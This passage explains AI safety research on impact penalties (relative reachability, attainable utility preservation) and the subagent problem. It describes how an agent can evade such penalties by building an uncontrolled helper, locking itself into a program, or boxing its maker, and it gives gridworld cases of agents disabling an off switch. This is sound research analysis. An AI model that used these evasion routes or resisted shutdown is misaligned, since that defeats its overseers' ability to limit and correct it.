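Relative reachability keeps a separate account for every state. Let $\text{Reach}(x;y)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. If it takes $N$ steps by the best route, the value is $\gamma_r^N$, where $\gamma_r$ is a discount of at most 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state five steps away scores 0.95, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. For an agent in state $c$ with baseline state $b$, the penalty is the average loss over all $K$ states of the world:

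$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y}\max\bigl(0,\;\text{Reach}(b;y) - \text{Reach}(c;y)\bigr).$$

In the example with outcomes a to e and no discounting, losing d gives a penalty of $1/5$. Gaining e doesn't cancel this, because the formula sets each gain to zero before summing. An absolute version would penalise both changes and give $2/5$.

An earlier, simpler penalty measured only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine. In one test, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and every available push is irreversible. Agents with this penalty took the shortest route and wedged the box in a corner. Agents trained with relative reachability pushed the box to the side instead, because that penalty is larger for the corner, where the box can no longer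 be moved anywhere else.

Relative reachability still doesn't measure how much an effect matters to people. Suppose a world has one vase, which the agent can break, and one button, which permanently blacks out a million houses. The agent can reach all four states at the start. Either action leaves only two within reach, so both get the same penalty of $1/2$. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from human feedback, which would correct this if the feedback covered the houses.

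### Attainable utility preservation

AUP replaces states with goals. The designer supplies auxiliary goals, each in the form of a reward function. For goal $i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, Turner and colleagues define the penalty as

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|,$$

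and the agent maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The denominator is the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. Dividing by it keeps the penalty the same when all the auxiliary rewards are multiplied by ten.

The penalty takes the absolute value of the change for each goal separately, so a gain on one goal doesn't cancel a loss on another. For example, say that after doing nothing, the agent could get 1 unit for the first of two goals and 0 for the second. An action that reverses these amounts has a penalty of 2, and the agent loses $2\lambda$. If the agent destroys itself, it can no longer achieve anything, so the penalty equals the denominator and the agent loses $\lambda$.

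In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner explains why an impact measure should penalise both decreases and increases in an agent's ability to achieve other goals. Actions that use up resources, such as turning the whole planet into paperclips, leave the agent less able to achieve other goals. Actions that gain resources or improve the agent leave it more able to achieve nearly all of them, and these are the instrumental steps that worry safety researchers. He also proves that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other goal. However, the proof assumes that the other goals include all computable ones, and a designer can supply only a few.

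That earlier version measured impact in units of a deliberately trivial act, such as using a little energy to make one paperclip. The designer gives the agent a small budget of these units and increases it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned against this kind of gradual increase. Turner accepts that nobody knows what plans a larger budget allows until it is tried, and recommends ending the increases as soon as the agent is useful.

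He lists several ways to cheat the measure. An agent could build a device that feeds it whatever observations keep its scores for the auxiliary goals unchanged, while it pursues its main goal freely. It could also delay an effect until after the period the penalty covers. He conjectures that such tricks need at least one step that is useful only for lowering the penalty, so he proposes penalising any action that doesn't help with the main goal.

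### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 in five small gridworlds, each built around one kind of failure. In four of them, the agent earns 1 unit for reaching a goal square. In the first world, taking the direct route would push a crate permanently into a corner. In the second, it would make the agent bump into a person. In the third, an off switch ends the episode after two steps unless the agent disables it. The agent can't reach the goal in that time, so the best outcome is for it to leave the switch alone and not finish the task. The fourth is the vase on the belt, where the agent is rewarded for rescuing the vase. In the fifth, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should leave it alone.

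An episode lasted at most 20 steps. Each agent got 30 auxiliary goals, made by assigning every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about crates or people. The agent first spent 6,000 episodes learning by trial and error how well it could achieve each goal. The full version then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Turner and colleagues also changed one design choice at a time to see which tests the agent then failed.

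| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP (stepwise, absolute, rollouts) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decrease-only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
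| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Most of these failures match the arithmetic for the 2-bit robot. The decrease-only agent disables the switch because staying on doesn't reduce its abilities. Without a model, the agent can compare only one step ahead. It could still disable the switch a step later, so waiting and disabling look much alike. The agent with the inaction baseline puts the vase back, and the agent with the starting-state baseline stops the pallet.

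Relative reachability used an inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and absolute differences, and they attribute AUP's better results to those two choices. If they are right, the experiments provide little evidence about whether goals are a better basis for the penalty than states.

The starting-state result isn't settled either. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* reports a test with the same off switch in which every agent with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone, "probably because this is an irreversible action". Another possible reason is that shutdown ends the episode in that test, so the agent receives no further penalties. The 2-bit robot resisted because its penalty continued after it was off.

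The weight $\lambda$ had a sharp upper limit. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent receives the same penalty of $\lambda$ as it would for destroying itself. This leaves a reward of $1 - \lambda$, or 0.33 at the default of 0.67. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal. When $\lambda$ was small, it started pushing the crate into the corner again.

As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together, so that preserving a few protects many others. But these worlds are tiny, and nearly everything in them is within the agent's reach. By 2020 Turner was testing the method in SafeLife, a set of randomly generated worlds with far more states. With one random auxiliary goal, the agent completed most levels without damage, though it had some trouble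 generalising. He has since said that he expects more difficulty with effects far from the agent, since these may not change what the agent itself can do. The million houses could be such an effect.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* tested a related method, which rewards the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, but only those that would also have been achievable if it had done nothing. When this reward was calculated exactly, the agent caused no interference in the sushi world and no side effects in the vase world, the box world and a puzzle with two boxes. A puzzle with three boxes was too large for exact calculation, so a neural network estimated the same quantities. The agent then caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the reward.

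The most recent extension, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), replaces AUP's $Q$-values with scores from any source, so nobody has to calculate what the agent could achieve under each auxiliary goal. It also adjusts $\lambda$ while the system is in use, with conformal methods, which use past errors to keep the future error rate near a chosen target. This guarantees a bound on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes that holds after a finite number of trials. It is a better way to set $\lambda$ than trying values until something works. However, a bound on a rate is less reassuring when a single bad outcome would be a disaster, and it relies on someone noticing the bad outcomes.

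### Whether charging for gains cripples the agent

Krakovna objected to AUP's use of absolute differences soon after Turner proposed it in 2018. She agreed that penalising gains in ability counteracts the incentive to avoid shutdown, but thought it could also cripple the agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety requires. She preferred to address shutdown with a more specialised technique. She argued that people build advanced AI to have a large beneficial effect, so a penalty should target harmful side effects rather than useful gains.

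Her main example was the off switch. In the gridworld, either a supervisor's command or an obstacle could stop the agent, and an agent that may not increase its abilities lets both stop it. The 2-bit robot has the same difficulty. Suppose a draught is about to blow a door shut and trap the robot where it can't act. Its empowerment will be 0 if it does nothing and 2 bits if it wedges the door open. Resisting a person who has come to switch it off also raises its empowerment from 0 to 2 bits. If the same 10-unit job is at stake in both cases, any $\beta$ low enough to let the robot wedge the door also lets it resist the person.

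Turner replied that the designer can raise the agent's impact budget until it gets past the obstacle. He also thought that a capable agent would usually find a less direct way to do the job with low impact. For instance, it might not need to drive a car itself if it could build a self-driving one and start it with a single action. The two examples with the 2-bit robot suggest that raising the budget isn't enough, at least for empowerment, because the larger budget also allows resistance.

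Krakovna answered the second point with the case of a car that will crash if the agent does nothing. AUP penalises preventing an event as much as causing it, so the penalty for staying on the road grows with the number of people a crash would hurt, until the agent prefers to let the car crash. Starting a self-driving car with one action avoids the repeated penalty, but it in effect compares everything that follows with inaction from the moment of launch, which brings back the problem of people's reactions.

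They also wanted different things from the penalty. Turner wanted it for limited systems that would answer technical questions and help researchers build something better, and he was glad that such a system wouldn't go far to improve itself. He didn't expect low impact to keep the world safe for long on its own, since somebody would eventually set the budget too high. Losing some capability is acceptable for a system like that, but it is a much bigger problem for a robot that has to work in a busy building, where draughts shut doors and people leave things in the way.

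An impact measure can't distinguish a supervisor from a draught, or a rescued vase from an open door, without some knowledge of what people want. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be useful without such knowledge. In her example, which she credits to Armstrong, an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether that counts as a side effect depends on whether anyone cared about the water in the bucket.

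## Handing power to another system

An empowerment penalty measures only what one agent can do. If a robot builds a second machine that it can't influence afterwards, nothing that machine does adds to the robot's empowerment, however much damage it causes. The same is true of caps on empowerment and penalties on changes from a baseline. A subagent can therefore take over the robot's job without the robot's restrictions.

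### Building a helper

Suppose the robot in the running example can now move in only one direction. Its four actions are then to move, work, build and self-destruct, and it still has 2 bits of empowerment. If it builds for two steps, it produces a helper that does the job on its own and takes no orders.

If the robot spends two steps building the helper and destroys itself in the third, it is in working order at the start of only three steps. The helper finishes the job, so the total is $10 - 6\beta$. If the robot does the job itself and then self-destructs, it gets $10 - 8\beta$. The difference is bigger for longer jobs. If the job took 20 steps, in a longer episode, the robot would get $10 - 42\beta$ by working alone and still get $10 - 6\beta$ with the helper.

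Once the robot can build a helper, a steady reward for work no longer keeps it from destroying itself either. Suppose each step of work earns 3 units of reward in an episode of 100 steps. Without a helper, the robot works to the end as long as $\beta$ is below 1.5, for a total of $300 - 200\beta$. If it builds a helper and destroys itself in the third step, the helper works for 98 steps and the total is $294 - 6\beta$. This total is higher than the first when $\beta$ is above about 0.03.

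A cap of 2 bits removes the robot's reason to destroy itself, but the robot can still hand power to the helper. It scores 10 whether it does the job or leaves it to the helper, so it builds the helper if that saves even a little electricity. The robot's score would be the same whether the helper had 2 bits of empowerment or 20.

The robot's control over the helper does affect the score. If the robot could also send the helper any of 12 orders, it would have 16 possible outcomes instead of 4. Its empowerment would rise from 2 bits to 4, doubling its penalty per step. The penalty is therefore lower when the helper ignores the robot.

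Empowerment does count the ability to build helpers if the look-ahead is long enough. A robot beside a heap of parts that could make any of 1,000 different machines has at least about 10 bits of empowerment. But this may not discourage the robot from building one. If one machine uses up all the parts, the robot can no longer make the other 999, so building it lowers the robot's empowerment, as breaking the vase did.

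### Armstrong's gridworld

Stuart Armstrong works through the problem in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), analysing a small gridworld by hand without training any agents. The agent earns 1 unit the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The penalty is a form of AUP whose single auxiliary goal, also worth 1 unit, is to get a robot onto a red button. The red button stands for something dangerous. Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot that spends too long near it might escape into the real world.

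Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. Armstrong doesn't give $\gamma$ a value, and the figures here use 0.95. The agent starts eight steps from the red button, so its ability to achieve the auxiliary goal is $0.95^8$, or about 0.66. Next to the agent are the parts for a subagent with the same abilities.

This penalty doesn't measure empowerment, but it too depends on what one particular agent could do. Armstrong calls such measures "indexical".

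Under the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent that does nothing never gets a penalty, because the actual state and the baseline state are the same. Once the subagent is running, the agent can stand still, so it can only be penalised for the steps before that. The agent assembles the subagent without legs, programs it to wait two turns and then do whatever the agent wants, and fits the legs last. During all of this, the agent could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its penalty is zero, and two turns later the subagent can act without restrictions.

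Rollouts look further ahead, but they assume that the agent follows a particular policy. The agent can program the subagent to preserve the agent's ability to reach the red button while the agent follows that policy, and to act without restriction otherwise. The penalty calculation covers only futures in which the subagent preserves this ability. In reality the agent stands still, which isn't the assumed policy, so the restriction on the subagent doesn't apply.

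This trick fails if the assumed policy is to do nothing, because the subagent then can't tell the calculation from reality. Turner and colleagues used rollouts of this kind for AUP. Armstrong argues that such rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent creates the subagent. The results for the inaction baseline then apply, and they depend on whether the penalty counts gains, losses or both.

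### Gains, losses and obedience

With an increase-only penalty and an inaction baseline, the agent has to stay at least eight steps from the red button. The short route to the blue button passes right beside the red one, where the agent's ability would rise from 0.66 to 0.95. If the penalty weight is high, the agent instead takes a winding corridor for 28 turns, so the blue button is worth only 0.24 to it.

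A subagent can take the short route in nine turns. If building the subagent takes five turns, the blue button is worth 0.49. When the subagent passes the red button, the agent is still eight steps away from that button, so the agent's measured ability stays at 0.66. This works only if the agent can't control the subagent. If the subagent obeyed an order to go south, the agent could have the red button pressed in one step, and its ability would count as 0.95.

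The penalty still restricts the subagent. If the subagent were going to step on the red button, the agent could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, and its measured ability would rise. The subagent must therefore avoid pressing the button, but unlike the agent, it may gain the ability to press it.

Decrease-only penalties are harder to evade. In a second map, the agent starts 15 steps from the red button, and the subagent has no legs unless the agent gives up its own. An agent without legs can't reach the button, so its ability falls from 0.46 to 0. An independent subagent can't make up for this loss for long. If it stays away from the red button, the agent's ability stays at 0, and if it presses the button, the reward is used up, because the button works only once. With an obedient subagent, the agent avoids the penalty because it can still order the subagent to press the red button.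 The agent can then send the subagent to the blue button instead.

An absolute penalty requires the subagent to obey the agent's orders, but only as fast as the agent could have carried them out itself. Suppose the agent is eight steps from the red button and gives its legs away. If ordered to the button, the subagent must go, and it must take eight turns to get there. If it were three steps away, it would have to wait five turns before setting off. Armstrong compares this to carrying very little cash but keeping a bank card.

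He concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker. An empowerment penalty is meant to stop agents from becoming too strong, so it has the weakness he describes. A penalty on lost abilities still works when there is a subagent. But Naiff and Goel point out that it doesn't stop the agent from gaining power, and a powerful enough agent can change a great deal while keeping all its abilities.

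These tricks might not work against a large set of auxiliary goals, because the subagent would have to keep its maker's ability to achieve every one of them at the right level. Armstrong replies that a capable agent has many more ways to act than a robot on a grid, and that its penalty only has to be lower than its other useful plans would incur, not zero. This is plausible, but he gives no worked example with many goals.

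A penalty on empowerment is much easier to satisfy, because empowerment is a single number. Suppose a designer penalises any change in a robot's empowerment from 2 bits. The robot can give its wheels and tools to an independent helper and keep a panel with four lamps, any one of which it can light. It still has four possible outcomes, so its empowerment is 2 bits and its penalty is zero.

### An agent that restricts itself

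Armstrong's most extreme subagent keeps its maker in a box. The subagent has promised to obey the maker in circumstances that will never arise, and the maker never gives an order. The subagent is then the original agent with fewer restrictions. Under an empowerment penalty, the subagent wouldn't need to make the promise, because the boxed maker has no empowerment over the outside world. The maker is also undamaged, so a penalty for self-destruction doesn't apply.

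The problem can arise without a second machine. Because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. In the gridworld, the agent's route to the blue button runs straight past the red one, so it could make itself unable to turn while walking and still reach the blue button. It would then never become more able to reach the red button as it walked past.

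The robot in the running example can do something similar. Suppose its four actions are to move left, move right, work and start a fixed program that it can't interrupt. The program makes the robot work for three steps and then stand still. If the robot starts the program at once, its penalty is $2\beta$ for that step. From then on its commands make no difference, so its empowerment is 0, but its body still finishes the job. The total is $10 - 2\beta$, which beats both the helper and self-destruction, and the robot does the job however large $\beta$ is.

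If the program also tipped a bucket of water over the electronics, the total would be the same, and the robot would count as a disabled agent while it did so. An agent with no state empowerment is therefore not necessarily switched off.

Self-restriction can be useful, as when the software agent gave up access to files it didn't need. But a robot locked into a program can no longer stop, though it still has every ability the program uses.

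A designer could respond by calculating empowerment from the robot's original list of actions, as if it had never started the program. That deals with a lock in the software, but the robot could get the same effect from its surroundings, for example by strapping itself to a cart on rails that runs past the red button. The penalty has to take the surroundings into account, because otherwise it would be the same in a locked room as in an open one.

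### Making the penalty register the subagent

In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, an earlier post by Armstrong, one commenter argued that a better choice of auxiliary goals would limit the problem. An agent can avoid the penalty only by building subagents that achieve none of these goals, so the designer could include a goal that any subagent is bound to achieve, such as reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed. The world stays in that state if the agent builds nothing and waits, but it changes if the agent builds a subagent and waits, so the agent is penalised for building one.

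Armstrong objected that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which he thinks is unsolvable. The commenter replied that it requires only the ability to recognise the starting state. That seems right, but the suggestion assumes a world that stays still when the agent does. In a building with clocks and people, the state soon changes anyway, which achieves the goal with or without a subagent. In a world that does stay still, pushing a crate also achieves the goal, so the goal alone doesn't distinguish creating a powerful subagent from moving a crate.

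Armstrong's other, stronger objection is that a penalty for creating a subagent has to be larger than the penalty for doing the job in some safer way, and an agent that does anything useful will incur some penalty. In the running example, a one-off penalty for building the helper changes the robot's choice only if it exceeds $2\beta$, the amount the helper saves. For the 20-step job, it has to exceed $36\beta$. The commenter answered that rollouts would make the penalty reflect what the subagent does. They would do so only for effects that the auxiliary goals cover. Armstrong notes that in an earlier version of the gridworld, where robots could gain the ability to teleport, the subagent could gain it even with rollouts, though its maker couldn't.

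Another approach is to measure the world instead of the agent's abilities. Armstrong and Levinstein do this with a long list of quantities. With an inaction baseline, changes to these quantities count the same whether the agent or a subagent causes them, which closes the loophole, at least for quantities on the list. With a stepwise baseline and no rollouts, this approach fails like the other measures, because the agent can do nothing while the subagent acts. Unlike penalising empowerment, measuring the world also doesn't penalise a robot for bringing in the bucket before any water is spilt.

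A commenter on the 2020 gridworld considered dropping the comparison with inaction from AUP, so that the agent would be penalised for its whole ability to achieve each auxiliary goal. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from getting too good at those goals, since their success could count towards its own score. The commenter explained that the penalty "does not distinguish between humans and sub-agents". Penalising the total empowerment of everyone and everything in a building would create the same problem, because a robot could lower that total by locking people out.

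### What counts as a subagent

To penalise the robot for its helpers but not for people, a designer has to say which systems are helpers. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong asks whether a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate would count as a subagent. An idea that spreads among people and changes what they do might be one too. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent could persuade a person to do its bidding instead of building anything.

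It is also hard to say what a simple subagent "could" do. In the gridworld, instead of sending a robot past the red button, the agent might roll a boulder past it. The boulder's momentum keeps it from turning towards the button, just as the robot's programming does, and Armstrong sees no clear way to count the robot's unused options without also counting the boulder's.

His best idea in 2015 was to define subagents by how they react. A meteor heading for the Earth will have a large effect if nothing intervenes, but a system that can plan and react might divert it. He rejected this definition because an agent could program its subagents not to react in whatever way the test used to identify them.

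In 2016, *Tackling the subagent problem* tried measuring how much information a helper uses. In its example, a paperclip is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the others. The owner of a simple robot has to go to sleep before a loudspeaker announces the right door. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that acts on the announcement always succeeds, so the difference in success rates shows how much information the robot processes. Armstrong still thought the approach would probably fail "without something more". It would also miss a helper that does harm by following a fixed plan, since that requires no new information.

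He also lists limiting the agent's outputs to a set that can't create a subagent. This doesn't require a definition of a subagent while the agent is running. As with the list of 16 approved commands, though, somebody has to check what the commands allow, including whether any combination of them can build or start one.

### Requiring subagents to accept correction

Later work has mostly tried to ensure that people can correct subagents, rather than forbidding agents from creating them. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Soares and colleagues had already proposed in 2015 that a corrigible agent should create only corrigible successors.

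*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that runs a car factory and can build a second assembly line for petrol cars. The line could be run by a subagent that stops it when the main agent sends a signal, or by one that keeps making petrol cars whatever happens. One design of the main agent was indifferent to building the unstoppable line, and a modified design avoided it.

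*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) predicts that where resources are limited and the future is uncertain, penalties for losing abilities will lead an agent to build only subagents that it can easily stop or give new goals. This fits Armstrong's result for decrease-only penalties, where the subagent had to obey. Minimising empowerment has the opposite effect, since every order the agent can give its subagent adds to the penalty. Also, an agent that can stop its subagent might not let people do so.

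*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) deals directly with people's control. An agent normally has a reason to build subagents that resist correction, because a correction might stop them from pursuing its goal. The paper's method lets the agent veto corrections to itself and all its descendants, then rewards it according to what it could expect if it used the veto, plus a small bonus for not using it. The agent therefore no longer loses anything by building subagents that accept correction, and a separate penalty discourages it from building any others. This seems sound, but the analysis assumes a known set of actions that create subagents of the wrong kind, and nobody has such a list for a robot that could hire a person or start a rumour.

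*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines five objectives with strictly decreasing weights: deference to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, low impact and the task. The low-impact term extends AUP to agents that can't see the whole state. In its one-step form, it compares the expected values of several auxiliary quantities before and after the action. It therefore measures the expected state of the world more than the agent's abilities. This should make it harder to evade by handing power to a subagent, provided the quantities reflect what the subagent will do.

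Nayebi claims a bound on the probability of safety violations that holds even when agents create further agents and the objectives are learned with some error. The bound depends on how accurately the system has learned each objective, and Nayebi says the remaining difficulty is whether the training data cover enough cases. Low impact ranks fourth among the objectives in this design, and obedience doesn't depend on it. An empowerment penalty could in principle take that fourth place, but it would favour subagents that ignore their maker, and the higher-ranked objectives would have to prevent the resulting harm.
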